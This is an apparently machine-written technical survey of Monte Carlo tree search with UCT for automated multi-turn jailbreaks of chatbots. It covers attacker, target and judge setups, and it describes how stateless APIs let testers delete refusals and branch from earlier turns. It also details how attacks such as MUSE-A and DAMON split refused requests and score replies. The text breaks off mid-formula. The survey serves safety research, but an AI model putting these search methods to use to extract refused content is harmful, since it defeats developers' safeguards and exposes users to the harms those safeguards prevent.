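# Monte Carlo tree search with UCT for multi-turn attacks on chatbots

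## Refusal training, jailbreaks and the conversation as a tree

Monte Carlo tree search plans a sequence of decisions by running many trials, recording how each one ends, and focusing later trials mostly on the choices that have done well so far. UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees) is a formula for picking the choice to try next. The method is well known from programs that play Go. Researchers have also used it to test the safety of chatbots, on single prompts from 2023 and on whole dialogues since 2025. In the dialogue tests, a program holds many conversations with a chatbot to try to get it to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The program treats the possible conversations as a tree in which every message opens a new branch.

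Much of safety training consists of single harmful requests, each followed by a refusal. It is not obvious how well this training carries over to longer conversations, and the results bear on that question.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, and that stage does not specifically train it to decline harmful requests. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) lists the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the chatbot to favour replies with high predicted ratings. Direct preference optimisation omits the second model and uses pairs of replies to the same input to raise the probability of the better reply relative to the worse.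 A third method replaces the human raters with an AI system.

When a model is trained on examples in which the better reply to a harmful request is a refusal, it learns to recognise such requests and decline them. This can take a lot of work. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts from several fields wrote prompts by hand to expose failures in early versions of GPT-4. These methods make refusal more likely on inputs that resemble the training examples, but they don't install a fixed rule, and only testing can show what happens on other inputs.

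The training examples are mostly short. *Defensive M2S* (2026) describes BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, as having 333,000 question-answer pairs, with labels in 14 categories of harm. Pairs are easier to label than conversations because an annotator can judge each one on its own. In a conversation of five turns (a turn is one message and its reply), the annotator also has to work out where things went wrong. Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, observe that most defences address single-turn attacks, and that training methods which do use conversations tend to treat each one as a single indivisible example. Commercial developers' private data may contain more conversations than a research dataset like BeaverTails.

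As early as 2024, *Speak Out of Turn* proposed safety training on multi-turn dialogues. It also noted that this is difficult because developers train chatbots to keep following instructions from turn to turn, and a skilled user can spread one purpose over questions that look almost unrelated.

### Red-team tests: attacker model, target and judge

A jailbreak is an input or a conversation that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Searching for jailbreaks so that the developer can fix them is a form of red teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy, to computer security. It reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse datasets for red-teaming language models. Twenty of them thought of the work as a search through an enormous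 space of possible texts. Nineteen worked on single-turn tests and only three on conversations, so testing has been biased toward single turns, much as training has.

People can search for jailbreaks by hand, but this is slow. In automated tests, a language model called the attacker model writes the messages, and the chatbot under attack is called the target. A judge, which may be a model or a person, scores how fully each reply meets the forbidden request. In most of these tests the attacker model has black-box access, which means it receives the target's replies but has no access to its internal workings.

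Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the task in one line. Given a harmful goal $G$, find an input $P$ such that

$$\text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P),\,G)=\text{True}.$$

By this definition, whether something counts as a jailbreak depends on the judge. Replies often mix refusal and compliance. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into full refusal, partial refusal (the model follows the set-up but withholds the forbidden content), partial compliance (it gives the content with warnings) and full compliance. It counts the last two as jailbreaks, but other researchers use different cutoffs.

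Automated judges also make mistakes. Chao and colleagues tested six of them on 300 prompts and replies, taking the majority vote of three human experts as the correct answer. A judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while GPT-4 reached 90.3% and Llama-3-70B 90.7%. The classifier that Mazeika and colleagues trained for HarmBench reached 78.3%. Of the replies that the experts had cleared, it marked 26.8% as jailbreaks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) rates this classifier as comparable to GPT-4, though it did worse in this test. Judging errors matter more for a search than for a fixed list of prompts, because a search steers towards high-scoring replies, including those that the judge scores too high. Mazeika and colleagues recommend doing the final count with a judge that the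 attack has not used.

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate. In HarmBench it is the share of test inputs that draw the forbidden behaviour from the target:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a test input, $f(x_i)$ the target's reply, $y$ the forbidden behaviour, and $c$ a judge that returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. For attacks that search, researchers normally count by request. If the judge records a jailbreak for 24 requests out of 100, the rate is 24%, whether the attacker model held one conversation per request or fifty. A rate therefore means little without the budget, that is, the number of turns, retries or calls to the target that the attack could use. Small settings matter too. With the older method of scoring by matching phrases, Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the target's reply could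 by itself change the rate by up to 30%.

Studies in this area often use two sets of requests, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 with text only and 110 that include an image. Its makers summarised the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote requests that would break the law or widely held norms, in seven subject areas from cybercrime to harassment. They reserved 410 of the behaviours for final tests and forbade developers from tuning attacks or defences on them. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests in ten categories that follow OpenAI's policies. It also has 100 harmless requests on matching topics, which help identify models that score well only because they refuse too much. The two sets are not independent, since 27% of JailbreakBench's harmful requests come from HarmBench and a related competition. Both sets list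 goals but supply no conversations, so in a multi-turn test the attacker model has to build one.

### The tree of turns

A chatbot produces each reply by extending the text in front of it, and that text includes everything said so far. Write $h_{t-1}$ for the history before turn $t$, $x_t$ for the new message and $y_t$ for the reply. Then

$$y_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_{t-1},\,x_t), \qquad h_t = h_{t-1} + (x_t,\,y_t).$$

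The sign $\sim$ means the model draws the reply at random from a probability distribution. The bar means the distribution depends on the whole history as well as on the latest message. The model can therefore refuse a request after one history and answer the same request after another.

This is enough to draw a tree. Each node is a history, and each edge is the next message, which leads to a new history once the reply has come back. Suppose the attacker model can choose among three actions at every turn, where an action is a kind of message to send, and call them A, B and C. Two turns look like this:

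```
Start (empty history)
├── A + reply
│   ├── A + reply
│   ├── B + reply
│   └── C + reply
├── B + reply
│   ├── A + reply
│   ├── B + reply
│   └── C + reply
└── C + reply
    ├── A + reply
    ├── B + reply
    └── C + reply
```

With three actions per turn, there are nine different two-turn conversations. In general, $k$ actions and $T$ turns give $k^T$ conversations, so three actions give 243 after five turns and 59,049 after ten. Ten actions give 100,000 after five turns.

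The drawing also leaves out the randomness of replies. If the tester sends message A twice from the same history, the target may refuse once and answer once, so the tree needs two nodes where the drawing has one. Two possible replies per message would turn the 243 conversations into 7,776. An action also doesn't fix the exact wording, so two messages under the same letter can differ. Some tests, such as HarmBench, remove part of the randomness by having the target always pick its most probable next word, but chatbots in ordinary use generally do not run that way.

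No tester can try every branch of a tree this size, but in a single chain of messages, one bad early choice spoils everything that follows. The search therefore uses the UCT formula to divide a limited number of attempts between branches that look promising and those it has hardly tried.

### Returning to an earlier turn

Tree search depends on being able to undo a step, which nobody can do in an ordinary conversation. This requirement is a serious obstacle in many applications, because the program would need a simulator of the world to meet it. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* that language models mostly remove the obstacle, because the program can paste the old text back in and continue from there.

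The programming interfaces that companies sell to developers make this easy. Anthropic describes its Messages interface as stateless by default, meaning that the server keeps no record of the conversation and the developer's program sends the full history with every request. OpenAI likewise treats each text-generation request as independent. Suppose a tester has sent message A and then message B, and the target has refused B. The tester's program deletes B and the refusal from its own copy of the history, adds message C and sends the result. The target receives a conversation in which B never happened. If a human user continued the conversation after the refusal instead, the refusal would remain in the model's input.

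Going back to an earlier turn also saves calls. Running all 243 five-turn conversations from scratch would take 1,215 calls to the target, five for each. Reusing the opening turns they share reduces this to 363.

The history sometimes includes more than visible text. OpenAI's reasoning models return encrypted records of their reasoning, and OpenAI tells developers to send them back unchanged, so a faithful copy of a node has to include them. The server can also store the history. In that case, according to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*, the developer's program continues a conversation by passing the identifier of a previous response. A tester who has kept the identifiers can use them to branch from an earlier response.

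In a public chat product, the operator holds the conversation history and the tester may have only a text box. If the product lets users edit an earlier message, the tester can still branch by hand. Otherwise, the tester has to open a new chat and repeat the opening messages, and the replies may differ the second time. If the target gives the kind of reply the tester needs with probability 0.8 at each turn, replaying three turns reaches a similar point only about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Replay is even less reliable when the product carries notes about the user from one chat to the next, because a new chat no longer starts from an empty history. Results obtained through an API therefore describe an attacker with more control over the conversation than many users of the public product have.

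### From trees of prompts to trees of dialogue

The first attacks of this family searched over single prompts, not conversations. GPTFuzzer (Yu and colleagues, 2023) borrowed from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. It began with 77 jailbreak templates written by people, had a language model alter them, and used a version of the UCT rule to choose which template to alter next. Each node in its tree is a single prompt, and the node's children are altered copies of that prompt. Yu and colleagues converted multi-turn templates into single-turn ones so that each trial would take one call. They reported success rates above 90% against ChatGPT and Llama-2, but these figures are for the whole system and do not isolate the contribution of UCT. Tree of Attacks (Mehrotra and colleagues, 2023) grew a tree of prompt variants without UCT. At each step the attacker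 model wrote four variants of every surviving prompt, a judge discarded those that had drifted off topic, and the ten with the highest-scoring replies went on to the next round. Against GPT-4 Turbo, this succeeded on 84% of 50 requests. Without branching the rate fell to 48%, even though that version made more calls on average (33.1 against 22.5). The comparison covers one target and a small set of requests, but it is early evidence that branching helps even without a multi-turn conversation. *Kov* (Moss, 2024) used UCT to search for strings that defeat refusal when added to the end of a request. It succeeded on all five requests tried against GPT-3.5, though three of them had also worked with no added string, and it failed against the GPT-4 of the time.

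In 2025, attacks began using dialogue states as nodes. *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) stored the entire conversation so far in each node, but used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best branches at each turn and permanently drops the others. UCT can return to weaker branches later. Yan and colleagues applied it to dialogue states in MUSE-A, the attack half of MUSE, as did Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) in *DAMON*. BLUEPRINT, the attack in *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026), also uses UCT, but its nodes are plans for the turns of a conversation. The attack carries out these plans against the target and scores them.

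## The theory of UCT and its limits

UCT adapts a solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has a limited number of tries on a slot machine with several arms. Each arm pays out at random around its own average, which the gambler doesn't know. Every try on the arm that has paid best so far leaves one fewer for finding out whether another arm pays better. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, treats every state in a search tree as a separate bandit, with the available actions as its arms. In a tree of conversations, the arms are the possible next messages and the payoff is the judge's score.

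### Regret and the UCB1 rule

The usual measure of how well a gambler plays is regret, the expected loss from not having played the best arm every time. If arm $j$ has true mean $\mu_j$, the best arm has mean $\mu^*$, and $T_j(n)$ is the number of times the gambler has played arm $j$ in $n$ tries, then

$$R_n=\mu^* n-\sum_j \mu_j\,\mathbb{E}[T_j(n)].$$

Suppose three arms A, B and C have true means of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the gambler has played them 10, 7 and 3 times. The expected winnings are 8.4. Playing A all 20 times would have brought 12, so the regret is 3.6.

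Some regret is unavoidable, because the gambler has to try the bad arms to learn that they are bad. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild conditions, it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of tries. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a simple rule that achieves this rate of growth for any payoffs between 0 and 1. They called it UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". The gambler plays each arm once, and from then on always plays the arm with the highest

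$$\bar{x}_j+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}},$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the arm's average payoff so far, $n_j$ the number of times the gambler has played it, and $n$ the total number of plays.

The second term is a margin of error. An average of a few payoffs can lie well away from the true mean, and the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality limits how often this happens. For $s$ payoffs between 0 and 1,

$$P(\bar{x}\le\mu-a)\le e^{-2sa^2},$$

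and the same limit holds for averages that come out too high. Auer and colleagues wanted the chance of such an error at try $t$ to be no more than $t^{-4}$. Setting $e^{-2sa^2}=t^{-4}$ and solving for $a$ gives $a=\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$. The logarithm comes from undoing the exponential and the square root from undoing the square. The fourth power is there because the proof adds up the possible errors over all values of $t$ and, for each one, over roughly $t^2$ combinations of visit counts, and this sum has to stay finite.

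Because of the square root, an arm needs four times as many plays to halve its margin. The logarithm makes the margin grow slowly while an arm is not being played, so every arm eventually gets played again.

UCB1 can pick a worse arm $j$ only if the best arm's average is unusually low, if $j$'s average is unusually high, or if $j$'s margin is still more than half the gap $\Delta_j=\mu^*-\mu_j$. The margin is no longer that wide once $j$ has had $8\ln n/\Delta_j^2$ plays, and bad luck with the averages adds only a constant:

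$$\mathbb{E}[T_j(n)]\le\frac{8\ln n}{\Delta_j^2}+1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

### The four steps and the UCT formula

In *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), Kocsis and Szepesvári applied UCB1 at every node of a search tree and named the result UCT. They wanted to save work by dropping bad actions early. A search that can ignore half of the actions at each of $D$ steps does only $(1/2)^D$ of the work, or 1/32 for a five-turn conversation.

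Each rollout (one trial run of the search from a chosen node to a scored end) has four steps. They read as follows for a conversation:

1. Selection. Start from the empty history and keep moving to the child with the highest UCT score, until you reach a node with an action that the search has not tried.
2. Expansion. Send a message of the untried kind and add the new history to the tree as a node.
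3. Simulation. Continue the conversation from there to an end, and have the judge score it. The score is the reward.
4. Backpropagation. Go back along the path to the start, adding one visit and the reward to the record of every node. (This has nothing to do with the backpropagation that trains neural networks.)

The simulation step varies most from program to program. In Go, the classic version plays random moves until the game ends. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Play Games?*, stopped at a fixed depth and had a language model estimate who was winning. Tabei (2026), in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, skipped the simulation and scored each new node directly. Zhou and colleagues also had the language model evaluate each new node, and after a failed run, it wrote a reflection on the failure to use in later attempts.

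The score that guides selection is

$$\text{UCT}=\frac{Q}{N}+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts that have passed through the node and $Q$ is the sum of their rewards, so $Q/N$ is the node's value. $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the parent node, and the exploration constant $c$ scales the bonus for rarely visited nodes. With $c=\sqrt2\approx1.414$, the formula is UCB1. A node with no visits gets an infinite score, so the search tries every child once before comparing them.

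### A worked example

Take a node with 20 visits and three branches, and set $c=1.1$.

| Branch | Visits | Value | Bonus | UCT score | Score after the target refuses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.6 | 0.602 | 1.202 | 1.124 |
| B | 7 | 0.3 | 0.720 | 1.020 | 1.025 |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | 1.099 | 1.199 | 1.208 |

The search narrowly picks A. Suppose the target refuses and the judge gives a reward of 0. A now has 11 visits and a value of 6/11, or 0.545, and its score drops to 1.124. The scores of B and C rise slightly, even though neither was visited, because the parent now has 21 visits. C now has the highest score and gets the next rollout. If A had earned the full reward of 1, it would have scored 1.215 and stayed ahead.

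If the target then refuses in C as well, C's score falls by 0.166, from 1.208 to 1.042, and the search goes back to A. This drop is about twice as large as A's after the earlier refusal, because a single refusal changes the average more in a branch with fewer visits.

The exploration constant $c$ matters a great deal here. With $c=0.3$, A starts with a score of 0.764, against 0.496 for B and 0.400 for C, and the search moves to B only after seven refusals in a row, when B leads A by 0.506 to 0.485. Any $c$ above about 1.106, including the standard 1.414, would have sent the first of these rollouts to C. Theory gives little help in choosing $c$. Auer and colleagues found that a version of UCB1 with a bonus adjusted to the observed spread of payoffs did substantially better in nearly all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

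### Convergence proofs and their gaps

A proof is harder for trees than for slot machines because the payoff of an arm in the middle of the tree depends on which actions the search chooses further down. Those choices change as the search continues, so the payoffs drift. Kocsis and Szepesvári set out conditions under which the search still settles on the best arm despite the drift, and argued by induction from the bottom of the tree to the top that UCT meets them. Their main theorem covers problems with a fixed number of steps $D$, a finite number of actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, and it multiplies the bonus by $D$. Under these assumptions, as the number of rollouts $n$ grows, the error in the estimated payoff at the root shrinks in proportion to $\ln n/n$ and the probability of choosing a wrong first action goes to zero.

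UCT was also tested on artificial game trees, with results averaged over 200 trees and 200 runs on each. Plain Monte Carlo search, which samples actions uniformly, settled at a significant failure rate. UCT converged to the correct move in a number of rollouts on the order of $B^{D/2}$, where $B$ is the number of actions per step and $D$ is the depth of the tree. The runs went up to 100,000 rollouts on one type of tree and a million on another. These tests used an exploration bonus that shrank with depth, an adjustment the plain formula does not include.

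*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) identified a gap in the proof, which requires the regret at each node to concentrate around its expected value exponentially fast and relies at one step on an independence condition that does not hold. Earlier work on bandits had already shown that UCB1's regret concentrates only polynomially fast, even in the standard bandit problem, because the best arm sometimes has an unlucky start. A run of $k$ bad payoffs is exponentially rare in $k$, but the logarithmic bonus grows so slowly that UCB1 can also take exponentially long in $k$ to return to the arm.

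Shah and colleagues repaired the result by changing the bonus. In place of $\sqrt{\ln t/s}$, for a node with $t$ visits and an action with $s$, they used a term that grows as $t^{1/4}/s^{1/2}$. With $n$ rollouts on a tree of fixed depth $H$, the error of the value at the root is then at most

$$\gamma^H\varepsilon_0+O(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the error of whatever evaluates the ends of the tree and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. They assume a finite set of actions, bounded rewards, and that the same action from the same state always leads to the same next state. For the original formula with the logarithm there is still no complete proof: Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, continue to describe its analysis as incomplete.

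The polynomial correction makes little difference to a short search. At 20 visits, the polynomial bonus is about 1.2 times the logarithmic one, a smaller change than researchers routinely make by adjusting $c$. At 10,000 visits, it is 3.3 times as large.

UCT converges eventually, but it can take an enormous number of rollouts. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a tree where this happens. At every step, the search can stop and collect a reward smaller than 1, or continue. The reward for stopping starts close to 1 and falls with each step, and only continuing to the end earns the full 1. Until the search reaches the end, the right path therefore looks worse than stopping early. They showed that the number of rollouts before UCT first finds the reward of 1 grows as a tower of exponentials ($e^{e^{e^{\cdots}}}$), with more levels the deeper the tree.

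Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in that proof and confirmed its conclusion. For a variant that explores more because it has a square root in place of the logarithm, their bound at depth 30 is at least $2^{256}$ rollouts. The whole tree has only $2^{30}$ endings, about a billion, so trying them all would be far quicker. At five or ten turns the bounds are too weak to be informative, so they do not predict failure in attacks on chatbots. But a conversation could plausibly contain a milder form of the same trap if some openings reliably earn partial credit and never lead further, while the opening that works looks unpromising for several turns.

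Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer rule that avoids UCT's worst case by using a larger bonus near the root. However, the search then samples the first actions almost evenly for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even when one of them is clearly useless.

### PUCT: adding a prior

UCT begins with no opinion about which action is best. The Go program AlphaGo and its successors used a different rule, PUCT, in which a neural network first assigns each action a probability $P$, called the prior. The score is

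$$\text{PUCT}=\frac{Q}{N}+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{N+1}.$$

For the three branches in the worked example, with 20 visits to the parent and $c=1.1$, equal priors of one third give scores of 0.749 for A, 0.505 for B and 0.510 for C, so the search picks A. If the network instead gives C a prior of 0.7, A 0.2 and B 0.1, C scores 0.961 against 0.689 for A and gets the next rollout despite its poor record. The prior matters less as a branch gets more visits, because the bonus shrinks in proportion to $1/(N+1)$ rather than $1/\sqrt N$.

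PUCT gives an unvisited action a finite score, so the search can skip actions with a low prior. This saves many rollouts when the list of actions is long. In a tree of dialogues, the attacker model could supply the prior by rating the possible messages before it sends any. A bad prior hurts the search, because a small budget may run out before the search tries an underrated action. PUCT's bonus is polynomial, like the one that Shah and colleagues recommend, and they note the resemblance. But Orseau and Munos proved that with equal priors, the number of rollouts PUCT needs on the same bad tree still grows at least double-exponentially with the depth.

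### Tens of rollouts

These theorems describe what happens as the number of rollouts grows large. Attacks on chatbots such as DAMON and BLUEPRINT use only tens of rollouts, since each one requires calls to the target and usually to an attacker model and a judge. With so few rollouts, the theorems guarantee almost nothing. For an arm whose mean is 0.3 below the best, the UCB1 bound on the number of times that arm is played is about 270 after only 20 total plays, and it doesn't fall below the total until about 570 plays. UCB1 may do much better than its bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

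Many of the early rollouts also go to first visits, because UCT tries every action at a node once before using its formula to choose among them. With ten actions per turn, the first ten rollouts try each opening message once, and trying every two-turn conversation once takes 100 more. A search with a budget of 30 rollouts can therefore use results to choose among openings, but it has little information about what follows any of them. With three actions per turn, 12 rollouts cover the first two turns.

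The averages are also unreliable. A branch that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row, so three failures are weak grounds for neglecting it. The bonus is meant to correct this kind of mistake, but doing so takes more rollouts.

UCT can still be useful on a small budget. Tabei used it with only 30 calls to a language model to find changes that would make a classifier accept a rejected application, such as one for credit. The method found more distinct solutions than three established alternatives. But the methods had different resource budgets, and Tabei also requested several proposals per call, so the comparison does not isolate what the UCT formula contributed.

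For safety testing, the lack of a guarantee matters mainly when a search fails. If the judge is right, one successful conversation shows that the target can be led to the forbidden content, even without a convergence theorem. But if 30 rollouts find nothing, the theory gives no reason to conclude that the rest of the tree is safe.

### Random replies

Shah and colleagues assume that an action always has the same result, as a move in chess does, but a chatbot can answer the same message in different ways. Later results partly cover this case. Tran and colleagues prove that the error still shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ when transitions are random, provided that the number of steps is fixed, the bonus is polynomial and the number of possible next states is limited. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) does not require a finite list of actions and still obtains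 convergence, but at a slower rate that depends on the depth of the tree.

UCT is still hard to apply to dialogue. A chatbot rarely gives the same long answer twice, so if each distinct reply opens a new node, the search almost never returns to a node by sending the same message again. Kocsis and Szepesvári warned that when few states recur, their method degenerates into plain Monte Carlo sampling. A program can avoid this by storing the first reply to each message and treating it as fixed. The same message then always leads to the same node, as a move does in chess, but the tree's values describe only conversations that begin with the stored replies. Alternatively, the program can make each node a sequence of actions and draw fresh replies on every visit. The values are then averages over many possible replies and take more visits to estimate.

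The proofs also leave out the drift that occurs when a language model learns during the search. UCB1 tolerates some dependence between payoffs, but an arm's expected payoff must stay the same whatever has happened before. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the language model reads reflections on its earlier failures, and in Tabei's it reads a record of earlier proposals and their results. If an attacker model learns from refusals this way, message A may work better on the twentieth rollout than on the first, and the old rewards then understate the branch's current value. This learning may well help the attack more than any choice of formula, but it breaks the assumption that rewards at the ends of the tree come from a fixed distribution.

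### An error-prone judge

More rollouts reduce the error from sampling, but not the error in the scores themselves. Guo and colleagues worked this out for a search in which a language model both shortens the list of possible moves and estimates the value of positions. The error of the result scales as

$$\frac{|\tilde{A}|}{\sqrt{N}}+\varepsilon_{\text{pruner}}+\varepsilon_{\text{critic}},$$

where $|\tilde A|$ is the number of moves left on the list, $N$ the number of rollouts, $\varepsilon_{\text{pruner}}$ the loss from good moves that the model left out, and $\varepsilon_{\text{critic}}$ the error in its estimates. Only the first term shrinks as the search goes on. The result is for two-player games without chance, such as chess and Go, but the parts have close counterparts here. An attacker model that proposes a few messages leaves out all the others, and the judge plays the part of the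 critic.

Evaluation errors are arguably worse for an attack than for a chess program. The rules of chess determine who won, regardless of the critic's estimates during the game. In an automated attack, the judge's score is the reward, so even a search that converges perfectly will converge on what the judge scores highly, which may not be a successful attack.

Stopping at the first success adds to the problem, because every scored reply is another chance for a false positive. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless replies as jailbreaks and its errors are independent. A search that scores 30 harmless replies has a 45% chance of recording at least one false jailbreak. Chao and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 26.8% for the HarmBench classifier, which would raise the chance to 96% after only ten such replies. These exact figures are unreliable because real errors tend to cluster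 on certain kinds of reply.

### Is regret the right thing to minimise?

UCB1 keeps cumulative regret low, which means that every poor choice along the way counts against it. This suits a gambler, who keeps the winnings from each play. A planning program gains nothing from its trial runs and cares only about the action it finally chooses. The appropriate measure is then simple regret, which *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) sets beside the cumulative kind:

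$$R(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu^*-\mu_{i_t}),\qquad r(T)=\mu^*-\mu_{i_{T+1}},$$

where $i_t$ is the arm played at step $t$ and $i_{T+1}$ the arm chosen after $T$ trials.

Tolpin and Shimony (2012), in *MCTS Based on Simple Regret*, argue that most people use UCT because it has worked before, and that its balance between exploring and exploiting is wrong for search because a program learns almost nothing from more trials of an action it is already confident is best. They kept UCB1 for the lower parts of the tree and replaced it at the root with rules that choose the current best action less often. One gives that action half of all trials, and the other uses $\sqrt n$ where UCB1 has $\ln n$. On bandits with 32 arms, averaged over 10,000 runs, at least one of the new rules had lower simple regret than UCB1 at every number of samples. The combined method also generally did better than UCT on random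 trees and on a sailing problem that Kocsis and Szepesvári had used, and was less sensitive to $c$. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, likewise conclude that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for a program that plans its next action by Monte Carlo search.

An attack on a chatbot has a different aim again, which is to reach one jailbreak in as few calls as possible. There is no final action to recommend because the successful conversation is the result. The branch with the highest average score may not be the one most likely to produce a jailbreak. Suppose branch A always draws a half-answer that the judge scores at 0.6, while branch C draws a refusal nine times out of ten and full compliance, scored at 1, the tenth time. C's average is only 0.1, but it is the only branch that ever succeeds. With $c=1.1$ and only these two branches, UCT gives C five of the first 30 rollouts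 unless one succeeds sooner, so it has a 41% chance of finding a jailbreak. Splitting the 30 evenly would give a 79% chance, and using all 30 on C would give 96%.

Rewarding only full jailbreaks gives the search no guidance in an attack that stops at its first success. *Max K-armed bandit* (2017) uses this kind of reward for gamblers who care only about the largest payoff. It does not count payoffs below a high threshold, which turns the problem back into an ordinary bandit. In the attack, however, every branch has a value of 0 until the first jailbreak, so the scores differ only in the bonus and the search always picks the branch with the fewest visits. UCT then does the same as taking the branches in turn. It can do better only if partial scores carry some information about which branches are close to a full success.

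Another option is to rank branches by the best reward seen in them instead of the average. *Practical MCTS-based Query Optimization* (2026) does this for database queries, where the aim is to find the single best plan. In a dialogue, the best score would show how close a branch has ever come to success, and repeated refusals would not lower it. However, a single lucky reply or mistake by the judge could keep the score high, whereas an average would gradually dilute its effect.

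The case for minimising cumulative regret is stronger than this example suggests. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) considers it the right measure when actions taken during the search have a real-world cost, and each call to a commercial chatbot costs money. Tolpin and Shimony's objection is also weaker when replies are random. In their setting there is little point in retrying the best action, but a message that fails once with a chatbot can succeed the next time, so it makes sense to return to a promising branch. If branches with higher average scores are also more likely to produce a full jailbreak, minimising regret and succeeding early require similar behaviour. That condition depends on the target and the judge, so it cannot be established by a theorem about UCT.

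## How published attacks build the tree and score refusals

UCT works on any tree, so the designer of an attack has to decide what a node contains, what the attacker model can do there, when a trial ends and how to score it. MUSE-A, DAMON and BLUEPRINT differ in these choices, so a refusal that counts only as a failure in one attack can mark the place to continue from in another.

### MUSE-A: a node is the dialogue so far

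In MUSE-A, an attack by Yan and colleagues, each node holds the whole dialogue so far, and the root is an empty dialogue. An action is a kind of message. Before the search begins, the attacker model uses three general strategies to list more than ten actions for the request. At each turn, the program picks an action, the attacker model writes a message of that kind to fit the conversation, and the target replies.

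The program then checks whether the conversation has weakened the target's refusal. It takes the history $h_t$, adds the original forbidden request $q$ and sends both to the target as a probe:

$$y'_t\sim p(\,\cdot\mid h_t,\,q).$$

The judge scores only $y'_t$, the reply to the probe. If that reply counts as a jailbreak, the rollout ends with a reward of 1. Otherwise the conversation continues from $h_t$ as if nobody had sent the probe, up to a limit of five turns. A rollout that reaches the limit without a success earns 0. Only the first new turn of each rollout becomes a node in the tree, and the later turns are used only to determine the reward.

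The probe keeps the search on its goal, because every success is an answer to the original request. It also catches a success at the earliest possible turn. But each turn takes two calls to the target, so a full five-turn rollout needs ten. The probe can also miss harm, because MUSE-A records a failure if the target has given the forbidden content in pieces but still declines the blunt request.

In Yan and colleagues' attack, the judge scores each reply from 1 (very unsafe) to 10 (very safe), and its instructions in the appendix say a refusal should score high. A score below 5 counts as a jailbreak, which the program converts to a reward of 1. The paper also defines a reward that rises with the severity of the violation, so a reader who mistakes the judge's score for that reward would conclude that the mildest replies count as jailbreaks.

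Three annotators labelled 500 replies to check this cutoff. GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with them 88.8% of the time with the cutoff at 5, compared with 84.2% at 4 and 80.2% at 6. The researchers chose the cutoff using the same 500 replies, so 88.8% is probably slightly too high. The scoring instructions also cover safety in general, including accuracy and fairness, and place misleading information in the most unsafe band. A reply that is wrong and useless to an attacker could therefore count as a jailbreak.

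A reward of 1 or 0 gives UCT no guidance before the first success. Node values become informative only if the search continues after a success, as it does in MUSE-A's published algorithm, which runs a fixed number of rollouts. Yan and colleagues then use these values to identify risky turns for safety training. Their settings list a cutoff of 5 for a node's value, but an average of ones and zeros can't exceed 1, so the paper and the code probably differ somewhere.

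### DAMON: answered and refused messages

DAMON works on a list of messages. Zhang and colleagues give each node four parts:

- a dialogue state, made up of the messages the target has answered, with its replies, and the messages it has refused or that come after a refusal
- a score
- a visit count
- the set of strategies available for splitting a refused message into smaller ones

The root contains the original request, which the target refused. Each action is a way of splitting a refused message into several messages. Suppose the attacker model splits the request into messages 1 to 4, and the target answers 1 and 2 but refuses 3. The new node stores 1 and 2 with their replies, and keeps 3 and 4 as the remainder. When the search returns to this node, the attacker model splits message 3 into, for example, 3a and 3b. The program then sends 3a, 3b and 4 after the stored messages and replies.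 It tries several such splits and makes each one a child node.

The rollout sends the remaining messages through to the end of the conversation. GPT-4o then scores the complete dialogue from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and the search stops as soon as a dialogue scores 5. A split produces up to five messages, so each level of the tree can add up to four turns to a conversation. The search is limited to ten iterations, but each iteration runs a conversation for every new child, so the total number of conversations can be several times higher.

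The score of a child $c$ changes the running average of its parent $s$:

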